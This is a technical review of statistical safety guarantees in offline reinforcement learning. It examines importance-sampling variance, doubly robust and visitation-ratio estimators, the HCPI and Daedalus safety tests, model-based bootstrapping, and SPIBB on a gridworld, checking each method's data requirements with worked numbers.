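
Xiao and colleagues show that the exponential term remains even if the behaviour policy is already within 2ε of the best. A safe algorithm can still satisfy its guarantee with little data by returning "no solution found", but it needs exponentially many trajectories to guarantee that, on every problem, it halves the remaining distance to the best policy.

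Their construction grew out of a 2015 remark by Li and colleagues that evaluating a given policy must also take exponentially many trajectories. Xiao and colleagues point out that the remark came without a formal proof. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that in large state spaces, the exponential amount of data needed for evaluation cannot be reduced in general without additional assumptions.

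### Weighting each reward separately

Per-decision importance sampling, the estimator in Thomas's second advertising study, weights each reward only by the decisions up to that point and requires no new assumption. If the return of 1 in the 20-decision case is split into a reward of 1/20 for each A, the always-A candidate needs about 1.6 million trajectories instead of 105 million. This method reduces the data needed by a factor of roughly H²/6, which exponential growth soon outweighs. It doesn't reduce the data needed in the chain problem, because the only reward there comes at the end.

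The finite-sample guarantee still holds because each trajectory provides one independent, unbiased value, which is nonnegative if the rewards are nonnegative. The truncated bound from the advertising study therefore applies as before.

Guo and colleagues reduce the number of weights by using *options*, which are routines that last several steps once chosen. If the candidate changes only the choice of routine, and each routine lasts at least five steps, then 20 steps contain at most four choices, and the worst-case variance scales with 2⁴ instead of 2²⁰. In a simulated taxi task with noisy observations, three-step routines reduced the mean squared error about tenfold. The method keeps its guarantees, but it requires both policies to be built from the same routines.

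They also propose an algorithm that drops all but the most recent weights when it estimates from the data that the older ones hardly matter. Its error was about a tenth of the other estimators' in a simulation with fifty nearly independent episodes per trajectory. Dropping weights introduces a bias, and they prove only that this bias disappears as the amount of data grows without limit.

### Adding a model without trusting it

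The doubly robust estimator of Jiang and Li starts from a model's prediction and uses importance weights only to correct its errors. It works backwards from the end of a trajectory:

estimate from step t = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · (rₜ + estimate from step t+1 − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)).

Here V̂ is the model's prediction of the candidate's remaining return, Q̂ is the same prediction given the next action, and ρₜ is the probability ratio for a single decision. (With discounting, γ multiplies the estimate from step t+1.) When the model is accurate, the term in brackets is small, so even a large ratio changes the estimate little. An inaccurate model makes the estimate vary more but does not bias it, provided that the analyst fits the model on separate data and knows the behaviour policy's probabilities.

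So a good model reduces the variance, but the estimate is valid even with a bad one. How much a good model helps depends on where the randomness comes from. If 20 A's always earn 1, every trajectory gives exactly the right answer with a perfect model. If they earn 0 or 1 by a coin flip, a perfect model only reduces the requirement from 52 million trajectories to 26 million. The 26 million equals the first lower bound, so no unbiased estimator can improve on it without further assumptions.

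Standard finite-sample inequalities still apply, but the values can now be negative, reaching about −524,000 in the coin-flip case. The truncated bound requires nonnegative values, so it cannot be used directly. Jiang and Li consider strict intervals too pessimistic in practice and use a normal approximation.

Jiang and Li tested the doubly robust estimator as a safety check on a version of mountain car with 100 decisions, three actions and a random behaviour policy. The program chose the candidate with the highest approximate lower bound, or kept the random policy if no bound exceeded that policy's performance. Doubly robust bounds led to much larger improvements than bounds from per-decision importance sampling. Most of the candidates were good, however, so the doubly robust bounds could have done better simply by accepting more of them. Jiang and Li therefore repeated the experiment with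 candidates designed to minimize the return. With 5,000 trajectories, and with both bounds set the same number of standard errors below their estimates, the doubly robust bounds were at least as safe as the importance sampling bounds. This result is encouraging, but the guarantee is approximate and the evidence comes from one task.

### Replacing the product of ratios

The largest reductions in the data needed come from estimating visitation frequencies. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) does this for tasks that continue indefinitely, by estimating how much more often the candidate would visit each state than the behaviour policy did. For a finite set of states and a fixed number of steps, the analyst estimates from the data where each action leads, then uses these estimates to calculate how often the candidate would be in each state at each step. Each reward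 is then weighted by a single ratio of frequencies instead of a product of ratios. In the one-state task, this single ratio never exceeds 2.

*Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) proved, for a visitation-ratio estimator, the first finite-sample error bound that grows only polynomially in every parameter. *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2020) added a high-probability bound for a related estimator. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) showed that with a finite table of states, the visitation-ratio estimate can equal one obtained by regression. In effect, the method relies on a fitted model of the environment.

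This makes the Markov assumption essential. Suppose drug A is fatal if a patient takes it at all 20 visits and harmless otherwise, and the recorded state omits the treatment history. Almost all patients who received A at the last visit did well, so the visitation-ratio estimate for the always-A policy is close to 1, although its true value is 0. Importance sampling on whole trajectories would avoid this error because it gives no weight to patients who ever received B. Jiang and Li warn that every assumption in evaluation reduces the credibility of the result. I find that warning hard to dismiss for a safety certificate, because δ does not include the chance that the state description is wrong.

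When there are too many states to count, the analyst also needs a function class, a set of formulas or networks that might describe the candidate's future return from each state. Jiang and Xie explain that including the right function in this class isn't enough, because one popular method, which repeatedly fits predictions to its own earlier predictions, can still diverge even with unlimited data. The usual remedy is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that for any function in the class, one step of reward plus that function's prediction for the next state must also give a function in the class. A richer class can violate this assumption more badly than a smaller one.

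Under this assumption, the error shrinks with √(C/n), where C is the concentrability coefficient for the candidate policy. The user generally can't calculate C. Jiang and Xie also describe a lower bound that can be calculated without C, which is the lowest performance predicted by any of the functions in the class that fit the data well enough. This bound is valid at finite sample sizes if the class contains the candidate's true value function, but Jiang and Li note that it is generally impossible to measure how far a class is from containing it.

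*Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines a visitation ratio with a value function. The result can be accurate if either of them is, but the method doesn't show whether either is accurate.

### Recent confidence intervals

*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes high-confidence off-policy evaluation, which bounds one policy's performance using data collected under another, as relatively underdeveloped. Its method generates artificial trajectories from a fitted model and measures uncertainty by the spread of the resulting estimates. This gives an approximate guarantee for problems with a finite number of states. *PERRY* (2025) gives two ways to construct intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data, which could help when real trajectories are scarce.

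*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) builds intervals for the return from a given starting state in tasks without a fixed end. It weights short segments instead of whole trajectories because weights for long segments are hard to estimate. For a candidate that differs from the behaviour policy, the stated coverage holds only in the limit of unlimited data and is reduced by a term for errors in the weights. An interval for one patient's return is also not a lower bound on the average return.

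According to *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025), estimating the behaviour probabilities from the data can reduce the variance of importance sampling in large samples, even when the true probabilities are available. But the bound on the bias contains a factor C²ᵀ, where T is the horizon and C equals 1 only if the two policies are identical. The clinic's doctors never recorded their probabilities, so over long horizons its estimates could suffer from bias as well as variance.

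Finite-sample results exist for long tasks. *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (2021) gives intervals for tasks without a fixed end that don't require knowledge of the behaviour policy, but leaves open how to choose the function classes rigorously from the data. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that, up to logarithmic factors, on the order of C⁵H⁷d³/ε² trajectories suffice for a task of H decisions when value functions are linear in d known features and the data have coverage C. This bound is polynomial in H, but at 20 decisions H⁷ alone is 1.28 billion, while 2²⁰ is about a million. Ignoring all the other factors, H⁷ becomes smaller than 2ᴴ only from 37 decisions onwards. The theorem is therefore relevant to very long tasks, but isn't a practical sample-size rule for the 20-decision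 task.

In some settings, longer trajectories help. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the value function is a sum of separate functions of a few relevant variables. Its error bound tightens and its confidence level improves as the total number of recorded steps grows, even if the number of trajectories stays fixed. Each step provides more evidence about the same environment, whereas in whole-trajectory importance sampling it multiplies the weight by another factor.

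*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of these intervals, notes that nearly all of them assume the candidate policy is known in advance. A safe algorithm that has to find its own candidate can meet this condition by choosing the candidate on one part of the data and testing it on another, which leaves fewer trajectories for each step.

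## Exact and approximate safety tests on the same data

The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas and colleagues, puts one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the other four fifths in a test set. It uses the training set to choose a single candidate policy and the test set to compute a lower bound on that candidate's performance. If the bound reaches the baseline, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

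Using every trajectory both to choose a policy and to test it can push the error rate above the allowed level, δ. Suppose the clinic did this with 20 new prescribing rules, all slightly worse than the doctors' habits, and each had a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If those errors were independent, at least one rule would pass 64% of the time. This is the multiple comparisons problem. The error rate can reach 2δ with only two policies, and a computer search considers far more, favouring those that happen to look good on the recorded data. Thomas tried choosing and testing on the same trajectories in preliminary experiments and found error rates far above the allowed level.

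With a separate test set, the algorithm chooses its candidate policy before using any test trajectory. It tests only that policy, so the guarantee holds however the algorithm found it. Later papers have reused this design. *SNPL* (2025) includes a version for several outcomes, which keeps the baseline policy if any outcome's lower bound is too low, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the split to language models.

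### Choosing a candidate that can pass

The policy with the highest estimated return is often a bad candidate, because its importance weights may vary too much for it to pass the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore use the training set to predict the lower bound that each policy would get on the test set. The prediction combines the mean and variance of the weighted returns in the training set with the number of trajectories in the test set. A policy's score is its estimated return if its predicted bound reaches the baseline, and the predicted bound otherwise. The optimizer CMA-ES searches for the policy with the highest score by repeatedly sampling policies and moving towards the better ones.

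With 50 trajectories, the training set has only 10. A flexible policy can score well on these by favouring whatever actions occurred in the two or three luckiest trajectories, and then fail the test. To limit this overfitting, the authors mix the new policy with the initial one:

candidate(a|s) = α · new(a|s) + (1 − α) · initial(a|s).

If α is 0.5 and the initial policy chooses an action with probability 0.4, the candidate must choose it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. Staying near the initial policy also limits the importance weights. The largest ratio for the action falls from 2.5 to 1.75, and over 20 such decisions the largest possible weight falls from 91 million to about 73,000.

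The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the training set into as many as 20 parts. For each value of α, it searches for the best candidate using all but one part, scores that candidate on the part left out, and repeats this for each part in turn. It then keeps the α with the best total score and searches once more on the whole training set. When data are scarce, this tends to keep the candidate close to the baseline. Every value of α requires up to 20 searches, and in his dissertation Thomas did not run the cross-validated version on more than 30,000 advertising trajectories because it took too long.

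### Three lower bounds

The exact version of the safety test uses the truncated bound from the advertising study. Thomas and colleagues compare it with two approximate tests, Student's t-test and the bootstrap. The t-test assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. The bootstrap instead estimates the mean's distribution from the data by drawing 2,000 artificial samples from the observed returns, with replacement, and computing the mean of each. The simplest bootstrap takes the 100th-lowest of those means as its 95% lower bound. Thomas and colleagues use the bias-corrected and accelerated version, BCa, which adjusts that rank for bias and skew.

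To compare error rates, they drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from the same long-tailed gamma distribution that Thomas used to test the exact bounds, and computed 95% lower bounds on its mean. They repeated this 100,000 times.

| Bound | What it assumes | How often it exceeded the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | Independent, nonnegative values with the same mean | Never |
| Student's t | A normally distributed sample mean | Less than 5% in small samples, approaching 5% in large ones |
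| BCa bootstrap | A sample that resembles the distribution it came from | About 5% at all sample sizes |

The t-test is conservative here because the data have a long upper tail. A sample with many large values has a high mean but also a high standard deviation, so its lower bound rises only a little. With a long lower tail, the t-test would fail too often. In Thomas's million trials, with samples as small as five, the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above the 5% that the guarantee allows.

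Values from this gamma distribution are much less extreme than importance-weighted returns. The largest of 2,000 draws is typically about five times the mean. In the mountain car data that the same authors used to compare exact bounds, the largest weighted return was more than 1,600 times the mean. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how the bootstrap behaves on such data. The authors also point out that medical researchers commonly rely on BCa, but that doesn't show it is reliable here either, because medical measurements rarely include values a thousand times the average.

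### Mountain car

Thomas and colleagues report that the exact version changed nothing with 50 trajectories but found improvements with 900. With cross-validation, it needed only 400. Without cross-validation, they compared the versions only at 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories, so the exact version may need well under 900. The t-test needed less data, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 200 trajectories, both of these approximate versions reached an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 5,000, all three versions found an optimal policy.

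The formula shows why the exact test couldn't work with 50 trajectories. The test set has 40, and the truncated bound uses two of them to choose its cut-off. With the remaining 38 and a cut-off of 1, the lowest the algorithm allows, the range term alone subtracts 0.23 from the sample mean. A cut-off of 10 would subtract 2.3, which is more than the best possible return. With 900 trajectories, a cut-off of 10 subtracts only 0.13. In large samples, the approximate tests can reduce the data needed by a factor of at most about 2.7, but in small samples the range term makes their advantage much larger.

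The task is also easier than the usual mountain car problem. In his dissertation, Thomas holds each action for 20 time steps, so an optimal policy reaches the goal in 5 decisions instead of 100. He did this partly because long trajectories caused numerical overflow in some of the bounds. Since the variance of importance weights can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, an exact guarantee on the original problem may need more than 900 trajectories.

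### Repeating the procedure

Thomas and colleagues also built Daedalus, an algorithm that improves a policy repeatedly. It keeps a list of policies that have passed the safety test, starting with the initial policy. In each round, it runs the listed policy with the highest estimated return to collect a batch of trajectories. It adds a fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set, then chooses and tests a new candidate. If the candidate passes and appears better than every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it to the list and empties the test set.

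Daedalus2, the variant used in the experiments, keeps the old test data. On mountain car it ran in batches of 50 trajectories, and with the bootstrap it found improvements after the first batch. With 200 trajectories, the approximate versions reached average returns between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single improvement from the same amount of data. An improved policy visits better parts of the problem, so its trajectories give more information about even better policies.

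However, each test can accept a bad policy with probability up to δ, so over k rounds the probability of accepting at least one can be as high as kδ. (The conference paper gives this bound as 2δ for any number of rounds, an error Thomas corrects in his dissertation.) The mountain car plot covers 900 trajectories, or 18 rounds, so at 5% per round, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy during the whole run is only guaranteed to be at most 90%. Lowering that bound to 5% by dividing δ among the rounds would require about 80% more test data in each round.

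Reusing test data weakens the guarantee further. If a candidate passes its first test, Daedalus2 runs that policy and uses the new trajectories to help choose the next candidate. Had the first candidate failed, the initial policy would have produced different trajectories and probably led to a different candidate. The old test data have therefore influenced the choice of the next policy to be tested on them. This problem doesn't arise before the first policy change, because every trajectory until then comes from the initial policy whatever the test results are. The exact version of Daedalus2 is therefore safe, in the per-round sense, up to that change.

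The influence is probably small. If only the yes-or-no result of the first test could affect the next candidate, there would be two possible candidates, and the next test's error rate would be at most 2δ. But Daedalus2 also uses the test data to estimate which accepted policy is best, so this limit doesn't strictly apply, and the authors don't prove another. They argue that the exact bound is so conservative that this should far outweigh the added error. That is plausible for the truncated bound, which never failed in the gamma simulation, but the argument doesn't apply to the bootstrap, whose error rate was already about 5%.

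Thomas and colleagues found no errors on their gridworld or in the advertising simulator, and error rates below 0.6% on mountain car for every version. They ran mountain car 100 times, so a nonzero rate below 1% must be a share of individual tests, not whole runs. If each test had an independent 0.6% chance of error, about 10% of 18-round runs would accept a bad policy at some point. The advertising result rests on only 10 runs, and a method that made an error in a quarter of runs would have about a 6% chance of showing none in 10.

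These error rates also depend on how often the search proposes bad policies. In the gamma simulation, any lower bound above the true mean counted as an error, but in the policy experiments, an error occurred only when a candidate worse than the baseline passed the test. If most candidates are good, even a lax test will rarely pass a bad one, so the low error rates are only weak evidence that the approximate tests would reject a bad policy.

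### How much data is realistic

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees require more data, but conclude that the amounts are realistic for digital marketing. Their experiments compare exact guarantees with approximate ones. They include no ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, so they don't measure how much extra data a guarantee requires. On mountain car, the difference between exact and approximate guarantees was large with a few hundred trajectories and had disappeared by 5,000.

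The claim about realistic amounts of data is justified for a large website. The advertising plot in the conference paper covers 3,000 trajectories, and the company's site has hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. The plots in the dissertation extend to 100,000 trajectories. Thomas considers 25,000 about a week of data for a small company, so 100,000 would take such a company about a month. He also writes that the approximate method improved the policy with as few as 1,000 trajectories, although the plot for a single improvement starts at 10,000.

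But the starting policy in that experiment was easy to beat. Its click rate was about 0.0027 per visit, which matches the rate Thomas gives for choosing at random between the two classes of advertisement. The improved policies in the plot stay below 0.0039, while the old policy in the dissertation's earlier evaluation study already had a rate of 0.00432. A random starting policy also keeps the importance weights moderate. No action can be more than twice as likely under the candidate, so the largest possible weight over 10 decisions is 1,024. A company that already has a well-tuned policy would probably need more data.

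*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* includes an independent version of the method, which mixes a trained policy with the baseline in steps of 10%, computes a t-test bound for each mixture on the test data, and returns the mixture with the highest bound. This brings back the multiple comparisons problem, because up to ten new policies compete on the same test set. The paper also sets δ to 0.9 or 1, a confidence level of 10% or zero. Its results can show how well the method finds policies, but not how much data it needs for a meaningful certificate.

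Thomas says that many other problems remain out of reach, particularly those with long trajectories or with candidate policies very different from the behaviour policy.

### Bootstrapping with a learned model

Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, use a model of the environment to try to get approximate bounds from less data. They resample the recorded trajectories 2,000 times, fit a model to each resampled dataset, and simulate the candidate in each model to estimate its return. The 100th-lowest estimate is the 95% lower bound. Because the candidate generates its own trajectories in the simulation, the method needs no importance weights. It also works when the behaviour policy's probabilities are unknown, as in the clinic, or when the candidate always chooses the same action in a given state.

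One test of model-based lower bounds used a version of mountain car with up to 100 decisions per trajectory. It used data from a random policy to evaluate a candidate policy that reaches the goal in about 35 decisions. Across 400 datasets of each size, the model-based bounds came close to the candidate's true performance with less data than bootstrap bounds based on importance sampling. The model-based bounds also exceeded the true performance much less often than the allowed 5% of the time, except with as few as two trajectories.

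This low error rate depends partly on how the model handles missing data. When an action never occurs in a given state in the data, the model keeps the car where it is. Every step subtracts a point, so this lowers the estimated return. The same method would have been unsafe if the model had instead sent the car straight to the goal.

More data can correct this kind of bias, but not the bias from a model of the wrong form. In a second task, an agent steers around cliffs, and its position and velocity change linearly. The bounds approached the correct value with linear models, but quickly settled too low with models built from squares and cubes of the variables and no linear terms. Here the error made the method overly cautious, but in another task it could push the bound above the candidate's true performance. Further data of the same kind would only cluster the bootstrap estimates more tightly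 around the wrong value.

Hanna and colleagues derive an upper limit on this bias:

bias ≤ 2√2 · L · r · √D,

where L is the number of decisions, r is the largest reward at one step, and D measures how far the candidate's trajectories in the model differ from those in the real environment. In principle, one could subtract this limit from the bootstrap bound. But D depends on the true environment, so the version that can be computed replaces it with the model's average prediction error. That error includes the environment's own randomness, which no model can predict. A single fair coin flip contributes ln 2, or 0.69, and the limit is then about 2.4 times the largest possible return even if the model is perfect. The authors say that the limit is too loose to subtract and use it only to explain when bias is likely.

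The paper's other method bootstraps a weighted version of the doubly robust estimator, which converges to the right value even if the model is wrong. But on the cliff task, a wrong model made the method's bounds worse than those from plain weighted importance sampling until there was enough data.

Weighted estimators are also biased. With a single trajectory, the importance weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, which reflects the behaviour policy instead of the candidate. The estimate shifts towards the candidate's performance only as data accumulate. Thomas found that this bias pushed bootstrap error rates far above 5% on small gridworld datasets when the candidate was worse than the behaviour policy. He and Hanna et al. argue that the bias is harmless for policy improvement, because a bound pulled towards the behaviour policy's performance will not wrongly show that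 the candidate is better.

The argument works if the baseline is the policy that produced the data. But in Daedalus, the baseline stays fixed at the initial policy's performance while the data increasingly come from better policies. An estimate drawn towards those policies' performance could exceed the baseline even for a candidate that is worse than the initial policy. The approximate version of Daedalus2 in Thomas's dissertation uses a weighted estimator, so it has this risk.

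Hanna and colleagues still recommend exact methods where safety must be strictly guaranteed and there is enough data.

### Testing a fixed list

An algorithm can also test several policies on the same data if it makes each test stricter. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. The user supplies a list of ℓ candidate policies and a requirement, such as a minimum level of agreement with the teammates. The algorithm tests each candidate at an allowed failure rate of δ/ℓ, so the chance that any candidate violating the requirement passes is at most δ. It can then choose the passing policy with the highest estimated return.

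With four candidates and a δ of 5%, the stricter tests need about 38% more data for an equally tight exact bound. With a thousand candidates, they need almost three times as much. Setting aside a fifth of the trajectories, as in the 2015 method, increases the total by 25% however many policies the search considers. The correction therefore requires more extra data than the split when there are three or more candidates. However, it allows a test of every policy on the list, while the 2015 method returns nothing if its one candidate fails. Zorzi and colleagues also set aside part of their data, which they use to estimate the environment's transitions and the teammates' behaviour for a doubly robust estimator.

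The exact test is flawed because the constant it adds to make the doubly robust estimates nonnegative, as the truncated bound requires, can be too small. The constant, which the test subtracts after computing the bound, is L(R + 2V), where L is the number of decisions and R and V are the largest reward and value. It doesn't depend on the importance weights, although these determine how negative an estimate can become. In the earlier coin-flip case with 20 decisions, the constant is at most 60, too small to offset an estimate of −524,000. Without a separate limit on the weights, the method therefore has no valid finite-sample guarantee. The experiments on the two larger tasks restrict the estimates to a fixed range, which prevents such extremes but can introduce bias.

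In the simplest task, three agents had to coordinate over 200 decisions, with δ set to 15%. With only 20 episodes, the t-test version returned a policy about a quarter of the time, and neither version ever returned an unsuitable one. In a two-player form of blackjack with 8,192 state-action pairs, the algorithm needed at least 5,000 episodes to return a policy regularly. On very small blackjack datasets, the t-test version occasionally approved an unsuitable policy, while the version with the truncated bound did not. With per-decision importance sampling instead of the doubly robust estimator, the algorithm returned no policy even with 10,000 episodes.

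They also compared the tests with choosing the candidate that had the highest estimated reward. In blackjack this often selected an unsuitable policy, because the requirement was agreement with the teammate, not reward. Their largest task, in which two agents collect food together, required a minimum return. With 5,000 or more episodes of that task, choosing by estimated reward always returned a policy, and never an unsuitable one. The t-test version was equally reliable, but even with 10,000 episodes it returned a policy only about three quarters of the time.

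## Guarantees from counting visits: safe policy improvement on a gridworld

The safety tests described above accept or reject a candidate policy as a whole. If a clinic has thousands of records of common symptoms and only a handful of rare ones, a policy that does better on the common cases can fail the test because of the rare ones. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) proposes a method that can improve the policy in states with good data and keep the baseline in the others.

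The method starts by building a model of the environment from counts. If 100 patients in some state took drug A and 30 of them had no symptoms at the next visit, the model gives that transition a probability of 0.3. The next step is to bound the error of these estimates. For a state-action pair with N recorded visits, in a problem with S states and A actions, Petrik and colleagues use

e = √((2/N) · ln(S · A · 2^S / δ)).

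With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probabilities of the next states differ from the estimated ones by a total of at most e, for every state-action pair at once. The factor 2^S appears because the bound must cover errors in the combined probability of every set of next states. With 25 states, four actions and 95% confidence, e falls to 0.1 after about 5,000 visits to a pair. With 12 visits or fewer, e exceeds 2, the largest possible difference between two probability distributions, so the bound rules out no distribution.

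These bounds define a set of possible environments that probably contains the true one. A policy that does at least as well as the baseline in every environment in the set is therefore safe at the chosen confidence level.

### Judging both policies in the same environment

The usual check compares the candidate's return in its worst possible environment with the baseline's return in its best possible one. Petrik and colleagues give an example of how overly strict this can be. In a well-understood state, the baseline makes a choice that earns one point less than the candidate's. Both policies then reach a poorly understood state, which adds 10 points in one possible environment and subtracts 10 in another. The candidate earns 11 or −9 in total, and the baseline earns 10 or −10. The check rejects the candidate because −9 is less than 10, even though the candidate earns one point more than the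 baseline in either environment.

They propose to compare the two policies within each environment instead, and to choose the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage:

max over policies of min over possible environments of (policy's return − baseline's return).

This method is called robust baseline regret minimization. The baseline scores zero, so the chosen policy never scores less than that. The best policy may have to choose actions at random. In another of the paper's examples, one action gains a point over the baseline only in the first of two possible environments, and a second action gains a point only in the other. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees half a point on average.

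However, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Even finding the worst environment for a single fixed candidate policy is NP-hard, because the candidate has to do badly and the baseline has to do well in the same environment.

Petrik and colleagues therefore suggest an approximation that treats the transitions after the baseline's actions as known exactly. This makes the baseline's return the same in every possible environment, so a standard algorithm can find the candidate policy with the best worst-case return. They argue that the baseline usually generated the data, so its actions have the most records. But the method no longer has the formal guarantee. If the baseline takes every action with some probability, the approximation treats every transition as known, and the method becomes ordinary batch learning.

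The approximation was tested on a grid that represents customers moving through a website, with data from a random policy. With few samples, it improved on the baseline much more than the other methods did, while a policy computed as if the estimated model were exact could be far worse than the baseline. These results are averages over 40 runs, which can't show whether a method fails less than 5% of the time.

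### Copying the baseline where records are few

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* replaces the hard optimization with a simple rule. The algorithm, SPIBB, works as follows:

1. Count the visits to every state-action pair and build the estimated model.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than N∧ visits.
3. Calculate the value of each action in the estimated model under the current policy, starting with the baseline.
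4. In each state, give every marked action the same probability as the baseline does, and give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

"Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, and has nothing to do with the resampling method of the same name.

The table presents the paper's worked example of step 4 as a choice between four drugs. The last column is for a variant that is allowed to reduce the probability of a marked action but not increase it.

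| Drug | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough visits? | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Drug D looks best, but its estimate rests on too few visits, so neither version prescribes it more often. SPIBB also keeps prescribing drug A, which looks worst, because its estimate is equally unreliable, but the variant drops A.

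SPIBB's guarantee depends on the new policy taking rarely recorded actions with the same probabilities as the baseline. The new policy differs from the baseline only in how it chooses among well-recorded actions. After such a choice, it may take some rarely recorded actions, with the baseline's probabilities, before it can choose freely again. If the baseline collected the data, the data contain at least N∧ examples of what follows that choice. The proof therefore requires that the baseline collected the data, and it doesn't cover the variant, which changes how often the policy takes the rare actions.

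With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls below the baseline by no more than

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N∧) · ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ)) − predicted improvement,

where V is the largest possible return and the predicted improvement is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated model. (One printed version of the theorem leaves the logarithm outside the square root, but the proof puts it inside.)

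For a fixed V, the number of visits SPIBB needs grows with the square of the horizon 1/(1 − γ), so doubling the horizon quadruples it. With importance sampling on whole trajectories, doubling the horizon from 20 to 40 decisions could raise the data needed a millionfold. SPIBB's slower growth relies on the Markov assumption and a finite list of states.

### Eight million visits to every pair

The main test problem is a 5×5 gridworld with four actions. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right corner. With 75% probability it moves in the direction it chooses, with 5% in the opposite direction, and with 10% to each side. With γ = 0.95, the baseline has an expected return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6.

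From a theorem by Petrik and colleagues, the SPIBB paper derives an older condition, under which ordinary batch learning would be safe. Every state-action pair must have at least

N = (8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) · ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ)

visits. For an admissible loss ζ of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, the fraction is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6. The product is about 8.2 million visits to every pair.

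The baseline's return of 0.4 implies that it takes at least 18 moves on average to reach the goal. At about 20 moves per trajectory, 8.2 million visits to each of 100 pairs would take about 41 million trajectories, even if the visits were spread evenly. If the agent could run the new policy, Hoeffding's inequality would bound that policy's return to within 0.1 after 150 trajectories. This comparison slightly favors Hoeffding's inequality, because the older condition also guarantees a policy within 0.1 of the best possible one.

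The condition depends on the least-visited pair in the dataset, which often has no visits at all. In SPIBB, N∧ is a setting that the user chooses, and pairs below it no longer invalidate the guarantee. But the choice of N∧ determines how much the guarantee is worth. The main experiment uses N∧ = 5, for which the first term of the bound is

(4/0.05) · √((2/5) × 25.6) ≈ 80 × 3.2 ≈ 256.

The predicted improvement can reduce this by at most 1. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so a policy can't lose more than 1, and a bound of about 256 rules nothing out. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* reports tests with thresholds from 5 to 100, and at a threshold of 100 the first term is still 57.

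If the model predicts an improvement of 0.2, which is the whole gap between the baseline and the best policy, keeping the guaranteed loss to 0.1 requires a threshold of about 3.6 million. With no predicted improvement, it requires a threshold of 33 million, which is four times the older condition but applies only to the pairs where the policy changes. The largest dataset in the experiments has 10,000 trajectories, or roughly 200,000 moves in total, so with a threshold in the millions SPIBB would mark every pair and return the baseline every time. Even the lower figure of 3.6 million is more than 700,000 times the threshold of 5.

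### A hundred thousand datasets of each size

The authors generated datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, used each method to train a policy on every dataset, and calculated each policy's true performance. They repeated this 100,000 times for each dataset size and reported the average performance over all runs and over the worst 1% of runs.

Ordinary batch learning, which finds the best policy in the estimated model, beat the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of policies were sometimes catastrophic, even with large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large dataset may contain only one or two examples of them. If one of these turns out well by chance, the estimated model can make the action look excellent, and the policy then relies on it. State-action pairs with no data were less of a problem because they were given the lowest possible value.

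A robust method, which maximizes the return in the worst possible environment, did worse than ordinary learning. Its policy tended to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, instead of moving toward the goal. The method is supposed to include a safety test that returns the baseline if the new policy might be worse. With fewer than 50,000 trajectories, the new policy always failed that test, so the reported results omit the test.

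Another method by Petrik and colleagues subtracts a penalty of κ/√N from the reward of an action with N visits. On average it did about as well as the SPIBB variant, but some policies learned from small datasets did worse than the baseline. It was also very sensitive to κ. At 0.004 or more, the agent avoided the goal, and at 0.002 or less, the method behaved like ordinary learning. The value that worked was 0.003, but the theory requires about 100, so SPIBB is not the only method with a gap between theory and practice.

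At the 10% confidence level mentioned earlier, the t-test version of the importance-sampling test was close to safe but remained well short of the best policy. The authors found this level to be the best compromise among the values they tried. At zero confidence, the average return was highest, but policies from small datasets were often unsafe.

SPIBB with N∧ = 5 came close to the best average performance and was safe in the worst 1% of runs, apart from a slight shortfall with only 10 trajectories. The variant without a proof did better on both measures and stayed above the baseline throughout. Raising N∧ to 20 made both versions more cautious with small datasets, but they still came close to the best policy with large datasets.

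### Good results under an empty bound

These results are strong evidence that SPIBB is safe on this gridworld. At each dataset size, the average performance of the variant's worst 1% of policies stayed above the baseline, so the variant did worse than the baseline in fewer than 1% of runs. If it had done worse in 1% or more, every policy in the worst 1% would have been below the baseline, and so would their average.

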